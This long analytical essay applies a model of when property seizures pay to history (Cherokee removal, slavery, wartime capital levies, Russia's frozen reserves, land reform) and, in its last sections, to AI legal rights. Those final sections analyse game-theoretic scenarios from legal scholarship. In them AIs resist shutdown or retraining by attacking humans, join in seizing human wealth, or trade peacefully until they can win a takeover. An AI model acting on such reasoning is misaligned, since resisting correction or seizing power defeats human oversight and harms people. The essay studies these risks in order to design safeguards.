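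This agreement did not protect the people who already lived there. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native American population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, through disease, hunger, displacement and killing. The newcomers had taken the land from its earlier owners, but they could still respect each other's claims to it because they didn't expect anyone to treat them the same way.

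### The Cherokee removal

The Cherokees had a much stronger claim than the Tasmanians to share a legal system with the people who took their land. They had treaties with the United States that recognised their territory, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. That year Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the East. The Senate ratified it by a single vote, and a tally of treaties and battles would include it among the treaties. Soldiers began rounding up the remaining Cherokees in 1838, and several thousand people died in the camps and on the journey west.

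Assadi thinks the removal was a mistake even for the United States' own interests. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging tribes to take up modern farming. With modern farming, the tribes might have needed only a tenth of their land, and the United States could have obtained the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties instead. Assadi argues that tribes farther west learned not to trust American promises, which made the later wars longer and more expensive.

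Resistance to removal could be expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought it from 1835 to 1842, and the United States spent at least $30 million and lost about 1,500 soldiers in the war. It is harder to show that broken promises caused the later wars in the West. Tribes kept signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, and the larger army is another possible cause of the fighting. Assadi's cost also differs from the one in his Alaska example. Distrustful tribes raise c, the cost of the next seizure, but the Alaska example depends on q, and a white farmer in Ohio had little reason to think that Georgia's lottery threatened his own farm.

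Jefferson's policy was closer to Jackson's than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would obtain the tribal lands within the state. The following year Jefferson privately recommended letting influential Native Americans run up debts, so that they would sell land to pay them. By the 1820s many Cherokees were settled farmers, as he had hoped, but their government refused to sell any more land.

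Filan pointed out that even Jefferson's approach involved a good deal of expropriation, and asked whether Assadi thought such partial seizures were always irrational. Assadi said that Jefferson's plan had been economically rational, though not necessarily just. By his rough figure, then, it could be economically rational for a strong party to take nine-tenths of a weaker people's land. Reasons not to take everything therefore give limited protection to an owner who wants to keep most of what he has.

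Assadi also suggested that the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that the country would have had trouble policing Jackson because he was its president. But Congress came close to stopping him. The House passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by 102 votes to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides. The Act's opponents appealed mainly to the treaties, the nation's honour and Christian duty, and seldom to any fear that white farmers would lose their land next.

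## What if the seizure is cheap, coordinated and done only once?

White farmers could watch the Cherokees lose their land without fearing for their own, because they did not expect their government to treat them the same way. A seizure worries other owners only if they think another may follow and that it may reach them. The spillover risk, q, is therefore the rise in the chance of a further seizure, r, multiplied by the chance that a given onlooker would be among its victims, m.

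In the Alaska example, with the cost of the seizure and the lost trade set to zero, joining stopped paying once q passed about 0.51%. Suppose the other forty-nine states are equally rich, and a further seizure would strike one of them at random. Then m is 1/49, or about 2%, and r has to exceed 25% before a state loses by joining. (This ignores the state's share of the later loot, which would make joining more attractive.)

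To keep onlookers calm, a coalition can limit the seizure to a group they clearly don't belong to, which lowers m, or convince them that it will never happen again, which lowers r. American slavery relied on the first method, while one-time wealth taxes rely on the second.

### A line between groups

In 1705 Virginia's assembly ordered parish officials to seize and sell all the horses, cattle and hogs that enslaved people owned, and to spend the money on the parish poor. White Virginians kept their own animals. The same law forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order.

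Slavery took far more than livestock. It took people's labour every year for life, and then their children's. Yet white Americans' property was fairly secure by the standards of the time. They bought, sold, mortgaged and inherited both land and human beings. In 1860 slaveholders claimed almost four million people as property, with a market value of roughly $3 billion, more than Americans had invested in railways and factories combined.

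This seizure continued for about two centuries rather than happening once, and everyone could see that it would continue, so r was about as high as it could be. Other owners stayed calm because m was close to zero for anyone white. In 1662 Virginia had made a child's status follow the mother's. White onlookers knew their own ancestry, and no debt, bad harvest or old age could change it, so Assadi's point that every worker will one day retire has no counterpart here. Neighbours and slave patrols could usually tell by sight which group someone belonged to, which made the rule easy to coordinate on.

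The danger did spread to free Black people. Kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, including Solomon Northup, a New Yorker lured to Washington in 1841. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave by the start of 1860 or be enslaved. Free Black people therefore had good reason to fear enslavement, but few could vote and none held office in the South. People's fear for their own property protects the victim of a seizure only if those people have some power.

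Abraham Lincoln thought that white people should worry too. In a private note from about 1854, he argued that if colour justified slavery, you would be "slave to the first man you meet, with a fairer skin than your own". The next year he wrote to a friend that the Know-Nothings, a party hostile to immigrants, would extend the exception to foreigners and Catholics if they gained control. This is essentially Assadi's argument that an exception has no obvious stopping point. The Know-Nothings never took power nationally, so nobody tested the prediction. But by then the law had kept to the line between Black and white for generations, even though Lincoln thought that line arbitrary.

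White northerners eventually felt some of slavery's effects, mostly through its enforcement. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let federal officials summon bystanders to help catch people who had escaped, and denied the captives a jury trial. Many northerners who had cared little about slavery in the South resented having to take part in it at home.

### Who combines against whom

In an online debate about whether AIs would respect human property, one critic argued from the example of slavery that nearly everyone loses if theft is normal, but that a group can do better than under equal rights if it protects its own members' property and lets them take from outsiders. To do this, the group needs enough force and a clear marker of membership, so that its members can combine against outsiders without turning on each other.

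A rule that protects only white people is a good answer to Schelling's question, "If not R, what then?", because it gives the people seizing property an obvious place to stop. Leaving Alaska out of the protection doesn't, because it suggests leaving out Wyoming as well.

Another participant replied that it is hard to predict who will ally against whom. White Germans fought white Englishmen, though the two barely differed, and both sides looked for allies among peoples who resembled them much less. Assadi likewise argues that most natural ways to divide the world into two camps have never led to a war.

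The history of slavery supports both sides of this debate. The European empires fought each other throughout the eighteenth century, yet all of them kept slaves. But wars among white people gave them reasons to recruit Black allies. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to people enslaved by rebels if they would fight for the king. During the Civil War about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, and the Union's victory ended slavery. A favoured group can therefore split, as Hume expected of men's confederacy against women, but generations of enslaved people died before this happened.

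Abolition righted a great wrong, but it also shows another way to confine a loss of property, which is to limit it to one kind of property. Outside the District of Columbia, the government paid slaveholders nothing for claims worth some $3 billion, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbade anyone to compensate them later. Northern owners of factories and railways had little reason to think they would be next, because a claim to own a person was unlike a claim to own a railway.

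Assadi's example of a line that moved is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the famous words about failing to speak out when "they came for" other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He changed his mind when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of whom belonged to his congregation. He had assumed the Nazis would draw the line by religion, but they drew it by descent. An onlooker can be wrong about which trait the seizers care about, especially when the seizers are free to define it.

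But few Germans drew Niemöller's conclusion. Many took a share of the loot, apparently without fearing that their own property would be seized. The historian Frank Bajohr estimates that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods at auctions of Jewish property during the war.

### A tax that comes only once

A capital levy is a one-time tax on wealth. It usually applies to everyone above some threshold, so no dividing line protects other wealthy owners, and m is close to 1 for anyone rich enough to pay. These owners will feel secure only if they believe the government will not impose the levy again.

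In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth can be harmless. Suppose a man's only wealth is a factory worth $100, and the government announces that everyone owes 20% of the wealth they had yesterday. He owes $20 whether he runs the factory, sells it or leaves it idle, so he has as much reason to run it as before. Under a yearly wealth tax, however, he could reduce next year's bill by saving less or moving his money abroad.

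According to *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021), this result holds only if taxpayers don't see the levy coming and they believe it won't recur.

A larger levy requires a more believable promise not to repeat it, at least if people expect the next one to be as large as the last. Suppose an investor can buy a machine for $100 and get back $110 a year later, or earn $105 abroad, out of the government's reach. If he thinks there is a chance r of another 20% levy, the machine will bring him $110 − $22r on average, so he buys it only if r is below 5/22, or about 23%. If the next levy would take 50%, he buys it only if r is below about 9%.

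Governments have trouble making that promise believable because the argument for the first levy applies just as well to the second. Once the investor has bought his machine, the government can again tax existing wealth without discouraging investments people have already made, and he can see this in advance. This is the same kind of commitment problem that led the declining power to attack in Fearon's account. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous in 1977.

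O'Donovan adds that a second levy would be easier to carry out, because officials would already know how to value people's wealth and collect the money. In the seizure condition, the first levy lowers c for the next one.

The fear might also extend to other taxes. Keen (2013), an economist writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked what would stop a government that had imposed a surprise levy from suddenly ending the tax deductions that firms had relied on when they invested. Assadi's worry about Alaska is similar, but here the onlookers see a threat to a different part of their own wealth.

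O'Donovan thinks a government can often overcome these doubts by tying the levy to an obviously exceptional event, such as a world war. Taxpayers can then see why the government needs the money and why it would want to avoid needing it again. He contrasts this with Donald Trump's proposal in the late 1990s to pay off America's ordinary national debt with a one-time tax. Investors could reasonably have expected another such tax whenever politicians overspent.

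Voters may also provide some protection, because many dislike wealth taxes even when only the rich pay them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland and Ireland introduced temporary wealth charges and then extended them. Both governments faced a backlash and the charges expired soon afterwards, but people still paid them for longer than first announced.

### Where governments tried it

In 1989 the economist Barry Eichengreen reviewed the history of capital levies and found only one success, in Japan. He looked mainly at the years after the First World War, when governments across Europe had huge debts. In his account, most levies failed because democracies debated them for so long. Owners had time to move or hide their wealth, while inflation reduced the debts the levies were supposed to repay.

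In Germany and Austria, owners moved a lot of capital abroad. Landowners and small farmers in Hungary quickly forced their government to repeal its levy. Czechoslovakia collected only about half of what it had expected. These levies failed mainly because owners saw them coming, whether or not they also feared a second one. In the seizure condition, V shrank before the government could take its share.

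Japan's levy of 1946–47 raised more than 10% of national income in a single year, mostly from the richest 2% or 3% of the population. The government could buy any asset at the price its owner had declared, which discouraged people from undervaluing what they owned. Eichengreen thought the levy succeeded because Japan was under American occupation. The occupation suppressed parts of the democratic process, so owners had less opportunity to delay the levy. Owners could also blame the occupiers, so the levy did less damage to the reputation of later Japanese governments.

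Olson's stationary bandit restrains himself because he expects to stay, whereas the Americans' eventual departure helped make their levy believable as a single event.

*Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of France's levy of 1945, quotes Eichengreen's conclusion that his findings were "not encouraging" for people who hoped to reduce Europe's debts in this way. But O'Donovan points out that Japan was the only case from after 1945 in Eichengreen's survey. Many European countries also imposed levies at that time, and most of them worked much better than the earlier ones. Several of these levies used a valuation date that had already passed when the law was adopted:

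| Country | Date of valuation | Date of law | Rate | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | October 1944 | October 1945 | 5% | 7 years |
| France | June 1945 | August 1945 | 3–20% | 4 years |
| Austria | January 1948 | July 1948 | 1.5% a year | 8–22 years |
| West Germany | June 1948 | August 1952 | 50% | 30 years |

This largely solves the problem Eichengreen identified. West Germans could argue about the levy for four years, but selling a house in 1951 did not reduce a bill based on wealth held in 1948. According to estimates O'Donovan cites, the levy raised 71.4% of a year's national income, compared with 4.7% for France's levy and 3.4% for Austria's. Spread evenly over thirty years, a 50% charge comes to about 1.7% of the original wealth a year, before interest. West Germany's economy grew quickly in the 1950s for many reasons, but the levy evidently did not stop people from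 investing.

People who believed a levy would happen only once have also been wrong. Italy imposed one after the First World War, another in 1937 to pay for weapons, and another in 1947. Finland imposed levies in 1941 and 1945. A war is a convincing reason for an exceptional tax, but owners have less assurance that it won't be repeated if the government is preparing for another war.

The levies show that owners can accept a large loss and go on investing if they know how much they owe and can see why. Under War Communism, by contrast, peasants expected to lose their surplus again after every harvest. The levies also differed from taking everything Alaska has, because each owner paid by a general rule and kept part of his wealth, so no group had to wonder whether it still had any right to property.

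### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union barred transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly €210 billion of which its members hold. Most of this money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and central banks. Taking it would be technically easy, and the EU could present the seizure as a one-time response to a unique war. The case is therefore a good test of whether fear of alarming other owners restrains people when a seizure is easy and looks unlikely to be repeated.

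So far the EU has frozen the reserves but has not taken them. Russia still owns them, and a later government could release them. As bonds mature, cash builds up at Euroclear, which invests it. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that Euroclear held €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026 and had earned €3.6 billion in interest on them since January. The EU takes most of the resulting profit. Since July 2024 it has received about €8 billion, which it uses to support Ukraine.

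A long freeze still costs the owner a great deal. Suppose Russia gets its €204 billion back after ten years, without interest. If it could have earned 3% a year, it will have lost about a quarter of the money's value, or some €52 billion. A longer freeze would bring the loss closer to the whole sum.

Opponents of outright confiscation have warned that it would make other countries stop trusting the euro. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, said in 2025 that other countries might withdraw their reserves from the euro area. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell some European bonds if the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, seized Russia's money. The Saudi finance ministry denied making any threat.

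Saudi Arabia was not at war with anyone the EU wanted to help. But a line between aggressors and everyone else differs from a line of ancestry, because a country can cross it by its conduct. Onlookers can therefore stay safe by not invading anyone. The weakness is that the governments that decide who counts as an aggressor might also want the money.

The warnings matter because Europe borrows so much. At 3% interest, €210 billion is worth €6.3 billion a year. Euro-area governments owe roughly €14 trillion, so if nervous investors permanently demanded even a twentieth of a percentage point more interest, the extra payments would eventually exceed the gain. (Some of those payments would go to Europeans, so the loss to Europe as a whole would be smaller.)

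There is little sign of such a reaction to the freeze itself. According to the IMF, at the end of both 2021 and 2024 euros made up about a fifth of the foreign-currency reserves whose composition central banks disclosed. Central banks did buy much more gold, which they can keep at home. The World Gold Council counted more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade. Eichengreen and two co-authors found in 2023 that central banks tended to hold a larger share of their reserves in gold after the countries that issue the main reserve currencies imposed financial sanctions. The freeze is probably one reason for the purchases, but central banks also buy gold because they worry about inflation.

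We can't tell from these figures what would happen if the EU took the money. They also partly reflect how well the governments coordinated. The merchants who left Bruges could move to Aardenburg, but a central bank that sold its euros would find few other large currencies that were any safer, because the United States, Britain and Japan froze Russian reserves too.

### What the EU decided

Until December 2025, all EU governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could have ended it. The EU then adopted an emergency regulation by qualified majority, which requires broad support but gives no single country a veto. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the central bank's assets now stay frozen without a vote every six months, and would stay frozen even if the EU's other sanctions ended.

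The change removed a regular opportunity for the freeze to lapse. Legal scholars argued in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that the EU had effectively made the freeze permanent and exceeded its powers. Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's court.

A few days later, EU leaders discussed a "reparations loan" that would have let Ukraine use the cash at Euroclear. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid for the damage it had caused. Russia would have kept its legal claim on Euroclear, so supporters said this was not confiscation. But Euroclear would no longer have had the cash and would have needed money from somewhere else to meet the claim.

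The leaders could not agree on the plan, mainly because Belgium resisted it, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025). They decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets and lend it to Ukraine. The European Council (2025) kept the assets frozen until Russia pays reparations and reserved the EU's right to use them to repay the €90 billion. It also asked officials to continue working on the reparations loan.

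The seizure condition helps explain Belgium's position. All EU members would have shared the benefit, but the lawsuits would have targeted Euroclear, a Belgian company holding a sum equal to about a third of Belgium's annual output. Belgium's s was therefore small and its c potentially enormous. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank about €200 billion in damages from Euroclear, and in October another court rejected Euroclear's further appeal. Even without a seizure, Euroclear recorded €233 million in direct costs from sanctions and Russian countermeasures in the first nine months of the year.

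The question of using Russia's frozen reserves came back when Ukraine ran short of money again. Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026) reports that Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland urged the EU in August to reconsider. But in October senior officials told The Kyiv Independent that this was "at the bottom" of their list of options (*Russia's legal siege over assets continues*, 2026).

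In November the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion, again with borrowed money. The Commission also offered other G7 lenders a guarantee that future profits from the frozen assets could repay their loans, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that a summit ended on 27 November without an agreement and that the leaders planned to try again in mid-December.

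The EU has gone almost five years without taking Russia's money, even though Ukraine badly needs it and European taxpayers would rather not pay. This gives Assadi's argument some support. It is hard to say how much, because Belgium's fear of lawsuits and retaliation would have been a good reason to hesitate even if every other central bank had promised to keep its euros.

### When cheapness and coordination are enough

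With spillover risk split into its two parts, joining a seizure pays if

sV − c > r × m × H + D

A cheaper seizure lowers c, but it may also raise r, because onlookers can see that the next one would be cheap too. Suppose they are certain that another will follow, so r is 1, and that c and D are zero. In the Alaska example, anyone whose chance of being in the next target group was below one in 195 would still gain by joining. White Americans could be confident that their chance of being enslaved was lower than that, but Ohioans would face a chance of one in 49 if the next target were picked at random from the states other than Alaska.

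A promise to seize property only once has to be more believable when the next seizure would hit everyone, because m is then 1. With the same figures, r would have to stay below 0.51% if the next seizure took all of everyone's property, but could rise to about 5% if it took only a tenth. This is one reason governments have been able to tax wealth once without causing panic, while a promise to confiscate everything only once would be very hard to believe.

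The seizers might gain by breaking their promises, so those promises are weak evidence about r or m. Onlookers have better reason to trust a limit that the seizers would find hard to change. White people in Virginia did not have to trust the assembly's goodwill as long as white voters controlled it. Japanese owners knew that the Americans would eventually go home. By contrast, a government that seizes only from enemies or in emergencies can easily seize again if it can decide for itself who is an enemy or what is an emergency.

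Coordination can fail before or after the seizure. One necessary partner with a small share and a large risk can hold up everyone else, as the Belgian case showed. The members of a coalition must also expect not to turn on each other once the victim is gone. Thirty-one of fifty equal states would meet this condition in the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues.

Finally, the seizure must not destroy too much trade and investment. Slaveholders kept their victims producing by force, but seizing property from rentiers requires none, because workers can carry on as before. Rentiers are therefore in the greatest danger if they have an unmistakable trait that nobody else expects to acquire. Assadi's answer about retirement applies only if workers expect to become rentiers of the same kind.

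## What about a group that has no property to lose?

People who own nothing need not fear losing property in a later seizure. Only the danger of carrying out a seizure (c in the seizure condition) or the loss of their wages (part of D) can deter them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have worked out when the loss of wages is enough.

### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, describe a society in which a rich elite sets the taxes and the poor have no vote. The poor can revolt and take what the rich have, but a revolt also destroys part of the economy. A later version of the model, in lecture slides by Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, reduces their choice to a single comparison. Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolt would destroy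 for good. The poor now divide 1 − θ among themselves, and after a revolt they would divide 1 − μ. A revolt therefore pays if

θ > μ

Acemoglu calls this the revolution constraint.

Suppose national income is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy. By revolting, the poor would raise their income from 40 to 60. They would gain the 36 that remained of the rich's income and lose 16 of their own. If the revolt destroyed 70% of the economy, they would end up with 30 and would be better off not revolting.

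Even people without property have something to lose in a revolt, because their wages depend on the economy it would damage. But this restrains them less as inequality grows, since they have less income to lose and more to gain. Acemoglu and Robinson also expect more revolts during recessions, when there is less income for the disorder to destroy.

The rich would rather share some of their income than lose all of it, but the poor have reason to doubt that the sharing will last. The poor can organise a revolt only occasionally, and once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. Suppose, in the example, that a revolt is possible this year, that each later year has a one-in-ten chance of being another such year, and that the poor value a dollar next year at 95 cents. Even if the rich handed over all 60 in every year when a revolt was possible, this would be worth only an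 extra 8.7 a year to the poor, giving them the equivalent of 48.7 a year, compared with 60 after a revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson use another commitment problem to explain why elites gave poor people the vote. Voters can keep taxing the rich after the crisis ends, so the vote is a more believable promise of redistribution than a temporary payment. They think the threat of revolution was a large part of why Britain, France, Germany and Sweden democratised.

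### Why people with nothing still hold back

In this model, a revolt always succeeds if enough people join it, and nobody dies. Real rebels have to consider what happens if they fail. If failure would leave the poor in the example with nothing, a revolt makes them better off on average only if its chance of success is above two-thirds.

Slave revolts show how much the odds of success matter. Enslaved people in the American South and in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had almost no legally protected property. In Saint-Domingue they were about 90% of the population, and the revolt they began in 1791 ended slavery there. In the American South they were about a third of the population in 1860, and large revolts were rare. After Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, militias and mobs killed many Black people who had taken no part in it. H was close to zero in both places,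 but c was far higher in the South.

Rebels are also tempted to let others take the risk. Suppose a million poor people would each gain $20,000 from a successful revolt, and each person who joins raises the chance of success by one in a million. Joining then adds two cents to a person's expected gain. If joining also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he would do better to stay home, since he will get his $20,000 anyway if the others win. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this objection to theories of revolution in 1971.

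Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the problem by assuming that people who take part get private rewards. They cite Tullock himself for the view that revolutionary leaders concentrate on offering such rewards. The assumption fits the occupation of an estate better than the overthrow of a government, because occupiers can keep out anyone who stayed at home, while revolutionaries can't stop their neighbours from benefiting from the new government.

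Land invasions are therefore a good place to look for the effect of having little to lose. In 2010 the political scientist Daniel Hidalgo and three co-authors published a study of invasions of large estates in Brazil. They used rainfall to identify years when local incomes fell for reasons that neither landowners nor squatters could control. Poor people invaded more estates after such falls, and the effect was twice as large in places where land ownership was very unequal as in places with average inequality. This supports the model's prediction about hard times, although people may also invade land simply because they need food.

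### Giving land away

If poor people seize property because they have too little to lose, owners might protect themselves by giving some of it away. In 1994 the economist Herschel Grossman built a model of land reform around this idea. In his model, peasants divide their time between farming and seizing some of the landowners' income through theft, squatting or rebellion. A peasant with his own land earns more from an hour of farming, so he spends less time taking from landowners. A selfish landowner will therefore give land away as long as he saves more than he gives up.

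For example, suppose a landowner has 100 fields that each yield $1 in rent, and landless peasants take 40% of the rent. He keeps $60. If he gives them 20 fields and they then take only 15% of the remaining rent, he keeps $68. If they still take 30%, he keeps $56, which is less than if he had given them nothing. He breaks even if they take 25%.

In Grossman's account, new land restrains peasants by making their time more valuable, which raises c. Assadi's argument works only if they fear losing the land, which depends on q. A reform could therefore prevent unrest for Grossman's reason even if nobody believed that attacking a landlord put small farms at risk.

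Acemoglu and Robinson add that a promise of land may be better than a promise of money because land is harder to take back. But they warn that owners who expect a radical reform may try to stop it by force. They give the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

In the best-known reforms, after 1945, the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell much of their rented land cheaply and resold it to the tenants. In Japan, the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10% in five years. American officials supported these reforms partly because they feared communist revolutions, and none of the three countries later had one. This is weak evidence for Grossman's explanation, because American troops in Japan and South Korea, and martial law in Taiwan until 1987, could also have prevented revolution. The landlords also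 didn't choose to give up their land. The Americans occupied Japan, and Taiwan's rulers had recently arrived from the mainland and owned little of the land they redistributed.

Peru allows a better comparison. Its military government expropriated large estates between 1969 and 1980, organising the reform by zones and concentrating on the core of each zone. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, then began a war in the countryside. The political scientist Michael Albertus (2020) compared districts in these cores with similar districts just outside them, where the government had redistributed less land. He found fewer killings from 1980 to 2000 in the districts with more reform.

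Albertus thinks the reform worked partly because farmers now had more to lose by supporting the guerrillas, as Grossman's model predicts. The reform also created peasant organisations that could resist the guerrillas, weakened the appeal of the Marxist left, and made it easier for the army to gather information. His comparison doesn't show how much of the peace came from farmers having something to lose.

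A small reform may achieve nothing. In a 2013 study of Colombian municipalities, Albertus and Oliver Kaplan found that large land redistributions reduced guerrilla activity, but most of Colombia's reforms were too limited to do so. El Salvador's government took the largest estates in 1980 and turned them into cooperatives, but the country still had a civil war that lasted until 1992.

Land reform has had mixed effects on output. The economists Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang compared Taiwanese townships and found that rice yields rose where the government distributed land that had belonged to the Japanese. Breaking up private estates did not raise yields, though it did move workers into manufacturing. In the Philippines, a 1988 reform capped farms at five hectares. Tasso Adamopoulos and Diego Restuccia estimated in 2020 that it reduced average farm size by 34% and agricultural productivity by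 17%. They blamed most of the productivity loss on the fact that the government chose who received the land and forbade them to sell it. They estimated that the loss would have been about a third as large if owners had been free to sell the land above the cap to anyone.

A ban on selling land can keep the recipients from ending up with nothing again, but it also prevents Hume's remedy, in which land passes to whoever can use it best.

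### The legal position of AIs

Assadi applies the same reasoning to AI systems. He argues that an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose by rebelling, while one with wages and savings would risk losing them.

AIs are currently property and can't own property themselves. According to Salib and Goldstein, whoever owns an AI system can copy, change or delete it and keep everything it earns, and nobody has to honour a contract with it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright initially belongs to the author and a machine can't own property.

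Some American states have acted to preserve this situation. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would explicitly bar AI systems from owning land, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets, and would assign anything an AI produces to the people or organisations responsible for it. Legislators in Missouri proposed a similar bill. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to that effect.

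The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could get around these rules by setting up a company, putting an AI in charge of it and then withdrawing, so that it has no human members. The company would own the property, but the AI would decide what to do with it. Other scholars doubt that the courts would accept this. An AI can also control money without owning it, for instance if it has the password to a cryptocurrency account. It would then have something to lose, but no court would protect its claim.

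### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein think this legal position is dangerous. Their argument concerns AIs that are about as capable as humans and have goals that differ from their owners'. A company would rather have an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has good reason to shut the second one down or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has good reason to resist.

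In their model, humans and AIs each decide whether to attack or to ignore the other side. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or otherwise taking full control of them. An AI attack means doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are invented, and the AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
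| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by not fighting back. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

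Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. This is a strong assumption, but it may fit copies of a single system better than it fits human rebels. If the copies all have the same goal and care equally about achieving it, none of them has a selfish reason to let the others take the risk.

Humans could give AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work. Suppose this raises the AIs' payoff from obeying from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AIs now do better by obeying than by fighting, which yields 1,000, and humans still get more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs. But this arrangement works only if humans would get more than 4,000 by attacking passive AIs, because that amount has to be divided so that the AIs get over 1,000 and humans get over 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they lose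 whatever the AIs gain from it.

### What trade adds

Trade can benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Without an enforceable contract, whoever receives the goods first could refuse to give anything in return, so neither side would make a deal. If courts enforce contracts, each side gains 3 from every exchange. An AI also needs property rights so that others can't take its earnings, and a right to sue for injuries so that people can't get better terms by threatening to harm it.

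A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small exchanges prevent attacks because their value adds up. After 1,667 of them, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Neither side then wants to attack a partner it expects to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomised experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that even a modest financial stake can change how people vote, though voting for peace is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable seizure.

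The calculation leaves out the discount that people usually apply to gains they have to wait for. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. An AI that traded once a day could therefore discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer to trade, while one that traded once a month could discount it by only about 0.7% a year. Any chance that humans will revoke the AIs' rights counts towards that discount.

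A predictable end to trade would do even more damage. If both sides know that humans will have nothing left to sell after a certain date, then on that date they are back in the original game and both attack. Each would therefore prefer to attack slightly earlier, while the other is still trading. But the other can predict this too, and the same reasoning repeats for earlier and earlier dates until both attack now. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round.

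Human labour therefore has to stay valuable to AIs. Once AIs are better at everything, Salib and Goldstein expect it to stay valuable only if AIs are short of something that humans don't need. An AI short of computer chips could pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. An AI short of energy would compete with people for the energy they need to live, and it might do better to let them starve.

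### How Assadi's argument differs

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labour, so it could still hold if no humans worked. But it requires several AIs that own property and are each at risk from the others, whereas Salib and Goldstein's model has only one AI player.

Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, while Assadi expects AI companies to shape them. He thinks that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have to train AIs that wanted to hand over enough of their pay to cover the cost of making them. He expects this to give companies a stronger commercial reason to make AIs share human goals. The most generous AIs would then save little and have little to lose, but they would also need the least restraint.

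Owning a token amount of property would hardly deter an AI from joining a seizure. Suppose a million AIs could seize the $195.9 trillion that American households and nonprofits own and share it equally. Each would gain about $196 million. An AI with $1 million would come out ahead even if it were certain to lose its own savings. One with $20 billion would lose on average if joining raised its chance of losing those savings by more than about one percentage point.

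### Property as a means of attack

An AI with $20 billion could also buy computers, weapons and political influence, so in the seizure condition, wealth raises H but can lower c. If q is 1%, the $20 billion adds only $200 million to the deterrent. The grant makes a seizure more attractive if spending some of the money would make it more than $200 million cheaper.

Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, AIs without rights attack anyway, so granting rights can't make conflict more likely. They accept that it could make a later conflict worse, because an AI might trade peacefully until it was rich enough to win with almost no losses, and then attack. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to increase their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would be an effective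 punishment once AIs had rights, because the AIs would have money to lose.

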